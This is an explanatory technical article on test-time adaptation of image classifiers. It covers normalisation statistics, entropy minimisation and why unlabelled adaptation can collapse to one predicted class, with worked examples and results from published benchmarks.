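# Test-time adaptation of image classifiers: the main families of methods and how each guards against collapse

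## Adapting an image classifier while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained image classifier during use, from the unlabelled images it is given to classify. Suppose someone trains a network on clear photographs and then gives it foggy ones of the same kinds of objects. The fog lowers contrast and fades edges, and accuracy falls. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) measured such a fall in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, using small photographs of ten classes. Under dense artificial fog, their network classified 74.0% of the images correctly. Recomputing a few averages inside the network from the foggy images, without changing its weights, raised accuracy to 84.7%. Under heavy Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the whole picture, the same recomputation raised accuracy from 27.7% to 71.9%.

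These gains required no labels. Methods that change the weights can gain more, but without labels to correct them they can also collapse, meaning the model assigns every image to one or a few classes.

### What a method may use

A test-time adaptation method uses only the source model (the classifier as trained, with weights θ0) and unlabeled test images. It has no access to the training images. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) gave practical reasons for these limits in *Tent*. A company may release a model without its data to save bandwidth or to protect privacy or profit, and going through the training set again during use may take too much computation. The paper called the setting "fully test-time adaptation" and compared it with three older ones.

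| Setting | Data it needs | Loss before use | Loss during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Labelled images of the new kind | Supervised, on the new images | None |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled training images and unlabelled new images | Supervised on the training images, plus a loss that compares the two sets | None |
| Test-time training | Labelled training images, then unlabelled test images | Supervised and self-supervised, both on the training images | The same self-supervised loss, on the test images |
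| Fully test-time adaptation | Unlabelled test images | Whatever the source model's makers used | Unsupervised, on the test images |

Fine-tuning would work on fog if someone labelled enough foggy photographs. Domain adaptation does not need those labels, but it requires the foggy images and the original training set together before the model goes into service. Test-time training is closest to test-time adaptation because it also updates the model on unlabelled test images. It does so with a side task that needs no human labels, such as rotating an image and predicting the rotation. The network has to learn this task alongside classification from the start, so the method does not work with an off-the-shelf classifier.

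Not all published methods follow the rule of keeping only the weights from training. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what about thirty methods require, and many of them also keep statistics of the training data, a measure of how much each weight matters, or a small sample of the training images.

Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images p(x) changes but the relation between image and label p(y|x) stays the same, since a car in fog is still a car. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but the images within each class look the same. This can happen when a medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a clinic where most patients are ill. The large majority of methods target covariate shift, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test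 Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024).

### Logits, entropy and pseudo-labels

For each image, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which are positive and sum to 1. With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how undecided a classifier's prediction is. With natural logarithms, a two-class prediction of 0.9/0.1 has an entropy of 0.325, and an even split has 0.693, the maximum for two classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes the maximum is about 6.9. A prediction that puts probability 1 on one class has an entropy of zero. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a method can compute entropy on any test image. Entropy is useful because it tends to be higher when predictions are wrong. On corrupted images of 100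 classes, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and that stronger corruption raised entropy. However, a confident prediction can still be wrong.

Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss −Σ y_c log p_c, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. A pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, used in place of y. A hard pseudo-label assigns 1 to the most probable class and 0 to the rest, so the prediction 0.9/0.1 has a loss of −log 0.9, or 0.105. A soft pseudo-label keeps the probabilities as they are. If they come from the model being trained, the loss becomes the entropy, −Σ p log p, so pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation are closely related. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) gives the general form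 of the loss as an average over images of w(x) · d(ŷ, p), where ŷ is the pseudo-label, d measures how far the prediction p is from it, and w weights the image. A method can improve ŷ, give little or no weight to images with doubtful pseudo-labels, or choose a d that penalises disagreement with a wrong pseudo-label less severely.

Most methods reduce their loss L by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and each step moves the weights in the opposite direction: θ_new = θ_old − α ∇L(x; θ_old), where the learning rate α scales the step and the weights start at θ0. In the two-class example, suppose that the step could adjust the gap between the logits directly. The slope of the entropy with respect to the gap is −2.2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about −0.2. A step with α = 1 therefore widens the gap from 2.2 to 2.4, which raises the leading probability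 from 0.90 to 0.917 and lowers the entropy from 0.325 to 0.287, whether or not the leading class is correct.

### Normalisation layers

Much of test-time adaptation takes place in normalisation layers. An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of feature maps, or channels; one channel might respond to vertical edges, another to patches of green. A normalisation layer rescales these responses. It first standardises each value x with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, x̂ = (x − μ)/σ, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β, y = γx̂ + β. The layer computes μ and σ, its normalisation statistics, from data. Gradient descent sets γ and β, the layer's affine parameters, during training, with one pair per channel. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the layer in *Batch Normalization* and included γ and β because standardising alone would limit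 what the network can represent. If γ equals the original standard deviation and β the original mean, the layer returns its input unchanged.

A made-up example shows why fog upsets such a layer. Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photographs, and fog lowers these to 3 and 1. A response of 4 is then strong for a foggy image, but standardising it with the clear-weather statistics gives (4 − 5)/2 = −0.5, the value of a weak response. Using the foggy statistics gives (4 − 3)/1 = +1.

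The types of normalisation layer differ in which values they average over, and *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) describes them all with one formula that changes only in this respect. Batch normalisation averages each channel over all positions in all images of the batch. Layer normalisation averages each image over all its positions and channels. Group normalisation divides each image's channels into groups (32 groups by default) and averages within each group. Only batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. That is harmless in training but awkward in use, so Ioffe and Szegedy had the trained network switch to fixed statistics from the training data. In practice these are usually a running average that the layer maintains during training, as *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) defines them. In our example, they are the clear-weather 5 and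 2.

Batch statistics are reliable only when the batch is reasonably large. When Wu and He trained the same 50-layer network on ImageNet with 32 images per processor, it reached 76.4% accuracy with batch normalisation and 75.9% with group normalisation. With 2 images per processor, batch normalisation fell to 65.3%, while group normalisation stayed at 75.9%. An adaptation method that recomputes batch statistics from test images has the same weakness. Layer and group normalisation already compute their statistics from each image, so there are no stored statistics to replace, though a method can still train their scale and shift parameters, γ and β.

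### Predict, update, move on

In the usual online protocol, the model predicts the classes of a batch of test images, often 64 on ImageNet, and those predictions count towards its score. The method then computes its loss on the same images, takes one gradient step and moves on to the next batch, without revisiting earlier images. The gradient step can therefore improve predictions only on later batches. Recomputed normalisation statistics affect the current batch's predictions, because the layers compute them during the same forward pass.

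Offline adaptation can use the whole test set, and go over it several times, before making predictions. On corrupted ImageNet images, the entropy-minimising method of Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues reached 56.0% accuracy online and 57.7% offline, so adapting online lowered accuracy by less than two points.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates two settings for adapting to changing conditions. In the single-condition setting, the experimenter restores the source weights before each new condition, so mistakes made in fog cannot carry over into snow. Outside the laboratory, somebody or something would have to detect the change. In continual adaptation, the adapted weights carry over from one condition to the next, with no signal that anything has changed. The model can then learn from its own wrong predictions and make more of them (error accumulation), and it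 can lose what it learned in its original training. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran the entropy method from *Tent* in both settings on 15 corruptions of the ten-class images. It scored 81.4% with a reset at each change and 79.3% without resets, slightly below the 79.6% from recomputing statistics alone.

### The benchmarks

Nearly all of these experiments use artificial damage to standard test sets, for which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the recipe. They defined 15 corruptions:

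- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the test set. A program generates different fog for each image. Researchers may train their source models on ImageNet and other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions themselves, since the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they were not trained on.

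ImageNet-C applies the corruption recipe to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C each apply it to 10,000 test images, with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Adaptation papers mostly report accuracy at severity 5, the strongest level, where a standard 50-layer network classifies only about 18% of ImageNet-C images correctly.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the source models differ. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, the unadapted model scored 32.8% in *Tent* and 53.6% in the experiments of Wang, Fink and colleagues, whose network came from a study of training with heavy data augmentation. That gap is larger than most differences between adaptation methods.

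To test continual adaptation on ImageNet, researchers join the 15 severity-5 corruption sets end to end, in one or several orders. The full sequence has 750,000 images, but according to Maharana and colleagues the common version uses only 5,000 images per corruption, a tenth of the full number. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, found even the full sequence too short, since some methods that looked stable on it later fell below the source model on a longer stream. They also objected that difficulty varies widely between corruptions, which obscures any trend over time, and that every change is abrupt, whereas real weather usually changes gradually.

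Their replacement, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and fades one out as the other comes in. Severity moves in steps of 0.25 between 0 and 5. To hold difficulty constant, they corrupted 5,000 validation images with every pair of corruptions at every pair of severities, producing over 463 million images, and recorded an unadapted 50-layer network's accuracy on each combination. A run then follows a path of combinations that keeps this accuracy near a target of 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard). At each step, the run draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at random from the validation set, depending on its speed, then crops, flips and corrupts them. On CCC-Medium, a path from one corruption to the next takes about 34 steps, or about 68,000 images at the middle speed. Three difficulties, three speeds and three random orders make 27 runs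 of 7.5 million images each, or about 117,000 updates per run with batches of 64. The difficulty levels are calibrated only for that 50-layer network. A vision transformer, which has a different architecture, scores 42.0% on CCC-Medium before any adaptation.

CCC is longer and smoother than the sequences before it, but all of them use the same 15 corruptions and keep the set of classes fixed. Most also shuffle the images, so each batch contains a mixture of classes. Neighbouring frames from a camera on a car, however, show much the same objects. Maharana and colleagues warn that this biases batch statistics and can lead entropy minimisation to overfit to the few classes in view. They advise reading the published numbers as performance under controlled covariate shift.

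Methods in this setting fall into five families. The simplest recomputes the normalisation statistics from the test images and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Entropy minimisation takes gradient steps that make the model's predictions more confident, usually by updating only γ and β. Teacher–student methods keep two copies of the model. The student is trained on pseudo-labels from the teacher, whose weights are typically a running average of the student's. Meta-learning methods use the training data ahead of time to learn either the adaptation loss or starting weights that adapt well. The fifth family, regularisation and resets, keeps the weights near θ0 by penalising their distance from it or by returning some or all of them to it from time to time.

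## How adaptation without labels ends in one answer for every image

Researchers use "collapse" for two different failures. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026), it means that a model outputs only one or a few classes, whatever the image. In *RDumb* (Press and colleagues), it means that a model's accuracy has fallen below that of the unadapted source model. From here on, "collapse" on its own has the first meaning.

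Collapse and scoring below the source model often coincide. A classifier that predicts "geyser" for every ImageNet picture is right about 0.1% of the time, far below any source model. But a model can also score below its source without collapsing. The teacher–student method of Wang, Fink and colleagues averaged 14.9% on CCC-Easy, where the source model scored 34.1%. Each class makes up about 0.1% of the images, so a score of 14.9% requires correct predictions in roughly 150 classes or more, and the model must have been predicting many classes for a good part of the run.

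Collapse can look like an improvement in accuracy when some classes are much more common than others. Nielen and colleagues used a collection of mammograms labelled normal or abnormal, and in its most imbalanced part the more common class outnumbers the other by 5.15 to 1. A model that always gave the more common answer would be right on 84% of those images, so it would seem better than a source model that got 75% of each class right. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, avoids this because any constant answer scores 50% when there are two classes.

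Online scoring can also hide a collapse that comes late. Suppose a model is right on 45% of the first 45,000 images and then gives one class for the last 5,000. Its score for the run is still about 40%, although the model is now useless. Nielen and colleagues therefore held out a fifth of their medical images, adapted on the rest and scored the final model on the held-out fifth. On ImageNet-C they followed the usual online protocol.

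### Why a constant answer minimises entropy

A model that gives "geyser" probability 1 for every image has an average entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. A classifier that is certain and always right also has zero entropy, as does one that is certain and always wrong, because the loss uses neither the true labels nor any comparison between images.

*Tent* (Wang et al.) notes that too much progress on a side task, such as predicting rotations, can damage classification, so methods that use side tasks have to limit their updates. It claims that its own entropy objective does not need such limits, but longer tests later showed that it does.

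The gradient shows which way each update pushes. Take one image with logits z and probabilities p. Raising the logit z_k changes every probability, because the probabilities must sum to 1:

∂p_c/∂z_k = p_c(1[c = k] − p_k),

where 1[c = k] is 1 if c and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the entropy with respect to p_c is −(log p_c + 1). Multiplying the two and summing over the classes gives

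∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_c p_c(log p_c + 1).

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, so the expression simplifies to

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H).

Gradient descent on the entropy H raises the logit of every class whose probability is above e^(−H) and lowers the rest. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.949 and the threshold is 0.387, so an update raises the logits of the two leading classes and lowers the third, whichever class is correct. The gradient is zero when one class has probability 1, so the entropy loss can't correct a model that gives every image the same answer with full certainty.

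With two classes, the entropy depends only on the margin m, the first logit minus the second. Its slope is −m · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first class. The slope is zero when the model is undecided, at a margin of zero. It is steepest at a margin of about 1.54, where the model is 82% confident, and flattens as the model becomes more certain.

### Four images and one shared bias

If each image had its own logits to adjust, entropy minimisation would only make each prediction more confident, but in practice the images share the trainable weights. The shift β in a normalisation layer, for instance, moves one channel by the same amount for every image. A minimal example has four images, two classes ("cat" and "dog") and one trainable number, a bias b that starts at zero and that the model adds to every margin. A positive margin means "cat".

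| Margin | Probability of "cat" | Push on the bias, m · p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | +0.210 |
| 1 | 0.731 | +0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | +0.118 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.118 |

The loss is the average entropy, so the four pushes are averaged too, to 0.102. One gradient step therefore moves the bias towards "cat", the majority answer, by 0.102 times the learning rate.

With a learning rate of 1, the bias rises to 0.102, 0.215, 0.339, 0.476 and 0.623 over five steps. The fifth step takes the dog's margin from −0.024 to +0.123, and the model now answers "cat" for all four images. If the original answers were right, accuracy has dropped from 100% to 75%. Yet the average entropy, which the method minimises, has improved from 0.568 to 0.486.

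Each step is larger than the one before, growing from 0.102 to 0.147, because the dog image pushes back less as its margin approaches zero, while the least certain cat image moves into the range where its push is stronger. After the dog image's prediction flips, it pushes towards "cat" as well. The bias then keeps growing unopposed, though more and more slowly as the predictions approach certainty. With a smaller learning rate, the bias would follow much the same path in more steps.

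Entropy minimisation corrects a small bias when the images lie well away from the boundary on both sides, and makes it worse when they lie close to it. With margins of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, the pushes cancel and the step is zero, but if the bias shifts to 0.01, the next step adds another 0.0016 in the same direction. With margins of 3, 2, −2 and −3, the same shift produces a step of −0.0007, back towards zero.

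### Prediction bias before and after adaptation

In the example, the majority answer was also correct most of the time. A majority that exists only because the images have changed is more worrying. Prediction bias is the difference between how often a model predicts each class and how often that class occurs. Nielen and colleagues measured it before and after entropy minimisation in 50-layer networks with group normalisation. One set of networks was trained on ImageNet. The other was trained to recognise cancer in breast-tissue images from one hospital and tested on images from other hospitals, which use different scanners and stains.

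| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Before any adaptation, the network classified a quarter of all images in heavy fog as geysers. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes pictures look like geysers, which is plausible, although they did not test it. Entropy minimisation then led the network to classify nearly all the images as geysers. In a run that they plotted batch by batch, this took a few hundred batches of 64 images.

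The hospital 5 result would be dangerous in a clinic. The source model called only 15.0% of the images tumours, when 50.4% were, so it missed at least 70% of the tumours. Its balanced accuracy was about 64%. After adaptation it called every image normal, which missed every tumour and lowered its balanced accuracy to 50%.

An initial bias does not always grow. For hospital 4, the model began with too many "normal" predictions, 62.8% against a true 49.8%, and adaptation removed most of the excess. The four-image arithmetic would predict this if most images lay well clear of the boundary. Four cases are too few to say how large a bias must be before it grows, and a harsher change in the images probably worsens the bias and the features together. An intervention gives stronger evidence that the bias itself matters. When Nielen and colleagues reweighted the entropy loss so that each predicted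 class counted equally, they saw no collapses on any pair of hospitals, whereas plain entropy minimisation fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of them.

### How the explanations fit together

Nielen and colleagues trace the bias to merged clusters. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer divides the feature space into one region per class. After training, images of the same class form a cluster inside their own region. A change of scanner or weather moves the clusters, but the boundaries stay fixed because adaptation usually trains only γ and β. If the tumour cluster drifts across the boundary into the "normal" region, it overlaps the normal cluster. Images with similar features get similar gradients, so entropy minimisation tightens the merged group as a whole and has no information for separating the two classes.

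Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) had found in *The Entropy Enigma* that the failure came later, after an initial rise in accuracy. They ran the entropy method Tent for up to 50,000 steps on three sets of corrupted ImageNet images and tracked two quantities over 16 broad classes. The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the feature clusters are, and the shift distance measures how far they lie from each class's average features on clean images. The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was declining. During the improvement, tighter clusters went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70). During the decline, the clusters moved away from the clean class averages, and the further they moved, the more accuracy fell (−0.79).

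These accounts are compatible, because tightening clusters helps when they are in the right places and harms when they are not. In an appendix, Press and colleagues simulated clustering with artificial points. The points settled into the right groups when the cluster centres started in the right places, but when the centres started with a shift, the groups looked good at first and later mixed points from different classes. The shift distance may not separate drifting from merging, because it pairs each of 16 clusters with a different class average, so two classes that merge would probably raise it too. The accounts still differ on how often the damage is already there before adaptation begins, and the fog and hospital 5 results show that it sometimes is.

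Press and colleagues also mention that Tent kept its accuracy on CIFAR-10 even after 100 million images, an exception they don't explain. A model that keeps the ten classes well apart would be like the example of four images with margins of 3, 2, −2 and −3, where the bias corrects itself.

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) ran Tent on ImageNet-C snow at severity 5 and found that the logits grew rapidly in overall size and increasingly pointed in the same direction across images. The paper measures this alignment as the ratio of the size of the average logits over images to the size of the individual logits. The ratio is low when images favour different classes, because their logits largely cancel in the average, and it is 1 when every image has the same logits.

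Growth in the size of the logits cannot cause a collapse by itself. Suppose the four images shared a trainable scale that multiplied every margin, in place of the bias. The first gradient step would raise the scale by 0.184 times the learning rate, more than it moved the bias, and the entropy would keep falling as the scale grew. But no margin would change sign, so the model's answers would stay the same. The harm comes from the growing common direction, which is prediction bias measured on the logits instead of on the answers.

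The two papers do conflict on the size of the logits. Press and colleagues argued that growing logits are not the problem in most test-time adaptation, because the final layer stays frozen. Chen and colleagues trained only normalisation layers and still measured growing logits. Logits can grow even when the final layer is frozen, because larger features entering that layer produce larger logits.

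The papers also disagree about how much harm wrong predictions do. Press and colleagues used Tent to adapt a model to ImageNet images with moderate Gaussian noise, then measured accuracy on separate images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points when they adapted on all the images, and by 10.5 points when they left out the 45% that the model had classified correctly at the start. It still rose by 7.9 points when they left out every image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. Entropy minimisation evidently does not need correct predictions to reinforce.

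Chen and colleagues ran a similar test and often got the opposite result. They adapted only on images that the source model had misclassified, one at a time and at severity 5, and scored the result on the full test set. For a 50-layer network under noise, Tent's accuracy fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Averaged over five architectures and all corruptions, it fell from 29.0% to 21.7%. One vision transformer, however, improved under blur from 28.4% to 42.9%. The two experiments differ in severity, batch size and type of normalisation, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Wrong predictions may do little harm while they are spread over many classes, because the resulting updates to the shared weights partly cancel, and great harm once they concentrate on a few. This would fit both results, but neither paper tested it.

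An older explanation, proposed by Niu and colleagues in 2023, has fared less well. They noticed that gradients grow sharply just before a collapse, and blamed a small number of images with very large gradients. Nielen and colleagues ranked images by the size of their gradient on the source model, split them into groups and adapted on each group separately. The groups did about equally well where adaptation normally succeeds, and about equally badly where it normally fails. They concluded from this that large gradients are an effect of collapse. But their ranking uses only the gradients at the start, so it cannot rule out that collapse is caused by images whose gradients become large later in a run.

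Error accumulation is the same feedback continuing over time, which is why continual adaptation is harder than adapting to one condition. Xiao and Snoek list it as a general risk of entropy minimisation. The four-image example shows how the error spreads from one condition to the next. Suppose the bias of 0.623 carries over to four new images with margins of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. A source model would divide them evenly, and its first step would be zero. With the inherited bias, the margins become 1.62, 1.12, 0.12 and −0.38. The model classifies three of the four images as cats, and its first step moves the bias another 0.093 in the same direction, adding to an error that these images did not cause. Press and colleagues point out that this differs from catastrophic forgetting in continual learning, because the task never changes.

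### Where a guard can act

*COME* (2024) sorts the existing protections into three groups: leaving out unreliable images, keeping the weights close to their original values, and resetting the model when it starts to fail. All three leave the entropy loss unchanged. A method can also change the loss or the source of its targets, which makes five places to intervene.

A method can limit which weights it updates. If it updated only a scale shared by the four images, the dog would never be classified as a cat. Real methods cannot limit updates that strictly, since scaling one channel inside a deep network does change answers, and Tent and the collapses above involve only normalisation parameters. A method that only recomputes the normalisation statistics has no loss to minimise, so this feedback cannot start.

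A method can choose which images it adapts on, usually by dropping those with high entropy. Nielen and colleagues argue that this works because such images lie near the boundary, where images that have drifted into the wrong region tend to gather. Dropping them does not always help, though. The two least certain of the four images, with margins of 0.5 and −0.5, push the bias equally in opposite directions, so dropping them leaves the net push towards "cat" unchanged.

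Chen and colleagues object that filtering leaves the constant answer as a valid minimum of the loss, which the remaining images can still reach. A method can address this directly by adding a term to the loss that rewards predictions spread over the classes. In the example, such a term would have resisted the rise in the average probability of "cat" from 65% to 76% over the five steps. However, the usual form of the term favours an even spread, which would have been a false assumption here because three of the four images really were cats. It suits test streams in which the classes are about equally common.

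Another way to intervene is to change where the targets come from. In entropy minimisation, the model being trained produces its own targets, so any shift in its predictions immediately shifts the targets too. A teacher that changes more slowly would keep "dog" as the likelier answer for the fourth image for longer, which delays the feedback. But if the teacher's predictions are already biased, as they were in the fog, its targets will be biased too.

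Finally, a method can use penalties or resets to limit how far the weights move from θ0, whatever the loss or the images. In the example, the bias was 0.476 after four steps, just short of the 0.5 needed to change the dog's prediction. Resetting the bias to zero after every fourth step would therefore have kept all four answers unchanged, but it would not have corrected any mistakes the source model was already making.

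## Re-estimating batch-normalisation statistics

The simplest family replaces the stored mean and variance in each batch-normalisation layer with values from the test images and trains nothing.

### How fog moves the statistics

Fog blends every pixel with pale grey, which narrows the range of brightness. The effect on a network channel is often close to a scaling and a shift, so a response of x on the clear photograph becomes about ax + b on the foggy one. The channel's mean then moves from μ to aμ + b, and its standard deviation from σ to aσ. In the earlier example, where the mean fell from 5 to 3 and the standard deviation from 2 to 1, a and b are both 0.5, and the foggy response of 4 would have been 7 in clear weather.

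With the stored statistics, the standardised foggy responses have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas the following layers were trained with values of 0 and 1. Most of these networks next apply ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. If the responses follow a bell curve and the layer's affine parameters leave them unchanged, half of the clear-weather values stay above zero but only about 2% of the foggy ones do, so the channel carries almost no information in fog.

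Standardising with the foggy statistics gives

(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is exactly the value that the clear photograph would have produced. Both a and b cancel, so the method does not need to know them, or even that the change was fog.

The cancellation is exact only if a and b are the same at every position and in every image of the batch. Real fog thickens with distance, and ImageNet-C has different fog in each picture, so some of the change remains. Later layers correct part of it in the same forward pass. Noise is harder to correct because it adds a random amount to each response. Dividing by the larger standard deviation restores the usual range of values but leaves the noise in.

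Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested whether the statistics reflect the condition of the images rather than their content. They picked a layer at random in a 50-layer ImageNet network and compared its statistics across batches. The values were nearly the same for two batches of different clean images, but differed more between a clean batch and a noisy one, even when both contained the same pictures. This is why a few unlabelled images can be enough to re-estimate the statistics, provided they cover a mixture of classes.

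### The mixing rule

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the test statistics, and the stored ones are precise but out of date. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, combined the two:

μ̄ = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

Here μ_s is the stored (source) mean, μ_t is the mean of the test batch, and n is the number of images in the batch. The same weights apply to the variances. The prior weight N is the number of images the stored statistics count as. With N = 0 the layer uses only the test batch, and as N grows the layer approaches its unadapted form.

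Suppose the source mean is 0, the test mean is 3 and N is 16. With a batch of 64 images, the estimated mean is 64/80 × 3 = 2.4, most of the way to the test value. With a single image, it is 1/17 × 3 = 0.18, so the layer behaves almost as it did before adaptation.

A little algebra shows what N should depend on. Let Δ be the distance between the source mean and the true test mean, and let s be the standard deviation of the channel's average from one image to the next. The expected squared error of the mixed mean is

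(N²Δ² + n s²) / (N + n)².

The term with Δ is the error from relying on stale statistics, and the term with s is the error from estimating with few images. The total error is smallest at N = s²/Δ², whatever the batch size, so 16 is the best value when the shift is a quarter of the spread between images. If the shift were as large as the spread, the best N would be 1, and a single image would move the mean in the example to 1.5.

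Schneider and colleagues derived bounds for a similar model that also covers the error in the variance, and the best N under that model broadly agrees with their experiments. They recommend values from 8 to 128 when fewer than 32 images are available. But the shift differs between channels, layers and corruptions, so no single N suits the whole network. Maharana and colleagues consider having to choose N a limitation, and describe a later method, TTN (2023), that sets each layer's weight according to how much the shift affects that layer.

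### What the 2020 experiments found

Schneider and colleagues adapted 25 networks already trained on ImageNet to each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, and all 25 improved. Their 50-layer network classified 39.2% of the images correctly without adaptation, 48.6% when it adapted to batches of 8, and 50.7% when it adapted to all 50,000 images of a condition. These figures are averages over the five severities, so the accuracy without adaptation is well above the 18% usual at severity 5. With N = 0, adaptation needed a batch of about 8 images to improve accuracy, but with N = 16 even one image helped. Batches of 32 to 64 images were enough for most of the gain.

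Networks trained to withstand corruption also gained. The strongest 50-layer network in the comparison, trained with two kinds of heavy data augmentation, improved from 58.1% to 64.5%.

Other groups reached similar results in the same year. Benz and colleagues used 32 images per condition and raised a 50-layer network's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, recomputed the statistics for every test batch, which is the mixing rule with N = 0, and found that batches of 100 gave nearly all of the benefit. Performance fell only slightly when they computed the statistics from the first batch of each condition and reused them for all later batches, so the statistics need to fit the condition but do not need to come from the images being classified. When they used test statistics only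 in the last normalisation layer, the network did worse than with the stored statistics throughout, so the earlier layers have to be corrected as well.

Nado and colleagues trace the idea to AdaBN, a domain-adaptation method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2016. AdaBN computes the statistics from the whole set of new images.

The 2020 papers also found cases where the method does nothing or does harm:

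- On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, Nado and colleagues measured a fall from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics were still right for these images, so the batch only added estimation error.
- On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, Schneider and colleagues' network stayed below 1%. Its problem probably lies in which features it has learned, and new statistics cannot change those.
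- Large-scale pre-training removed the benefit. Schneider and colleagues saw no gain in a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and Nado and colleagues saw a loss in one whose training had drawn on 300 million extra images. Nado and colleagues suggest that so much data already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones.
- When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, accuracy hardly moved, from 38.9% to 39.1%. If fog gives a channel a mean of 3 and some other corruption gives it a mean of 9, the batch mean of 6 is wrong for both.

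Larger batches recover only part of the accuracy lost when test data mix different types of corruption. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) ran Tent, which also relies on test-batch statistics, on a mixture of all 15 corruptions. Accuracy mostly rose with batch size, up to 1,024 images, but stayed below what Tent reached when it adapted to each corruption separately.

### Why errors do not build up

Recomputing statistics cannot start the feedback that drives entropy minimisation to collapse, because it has no loss, changes no learned weights and does not use the model's predictions. If the layer also discards its statistics after each batch, earlier batches have no effect on later outputs. A running average does carry over a summary of earlier images, but its influence fades and it does not include the model's earlier predictions.

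In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested methods on a 7.5-million-image run of CCC-Medium with batches of 64. The source model scored 16.8%, and using test-batch statistics alone raised this to 27.3%. Tent, which adds the entropy loss to the same statistics, scored 1.2%.

Re-estimating the statistics protects against only this one kind of failure. A model that already labels too many foggy pictures as geysers may continue to do so, because new statistics do not necessarily separate clusters that have merged. The method can also score below the source model, which both Sójka and colleagues and Press and colleagues would call collapse.

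### Small batches

The typical error in an estimated mean is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. It is 0.32 times the standard deviation between images for a batch of 10, and 0.125 times for a batch of 64. These errors occur in every batch-normalisation layer, so the prediction for an image depends on which other images are in its batch.

Sójka and colleagues measured the drawbacks of re-estimating the statistics. They repeated each benchmark's sequence 20 times, except for CCC, which is already long. Two of the benchmarks change the style of the images rather than damaging them. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and DomainNet-126 takes a network trained on photographs and tests it on other kinds of image, such as sketches.

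| Benchmark | Source model | Test-batch statistics, batches of 10 | Test-batch statistics, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 75.1% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0% | 26.9% | 31.4% |
| CCC | 16.8% | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7% | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| Average | 36.4% | 42.1% | 46.4% |

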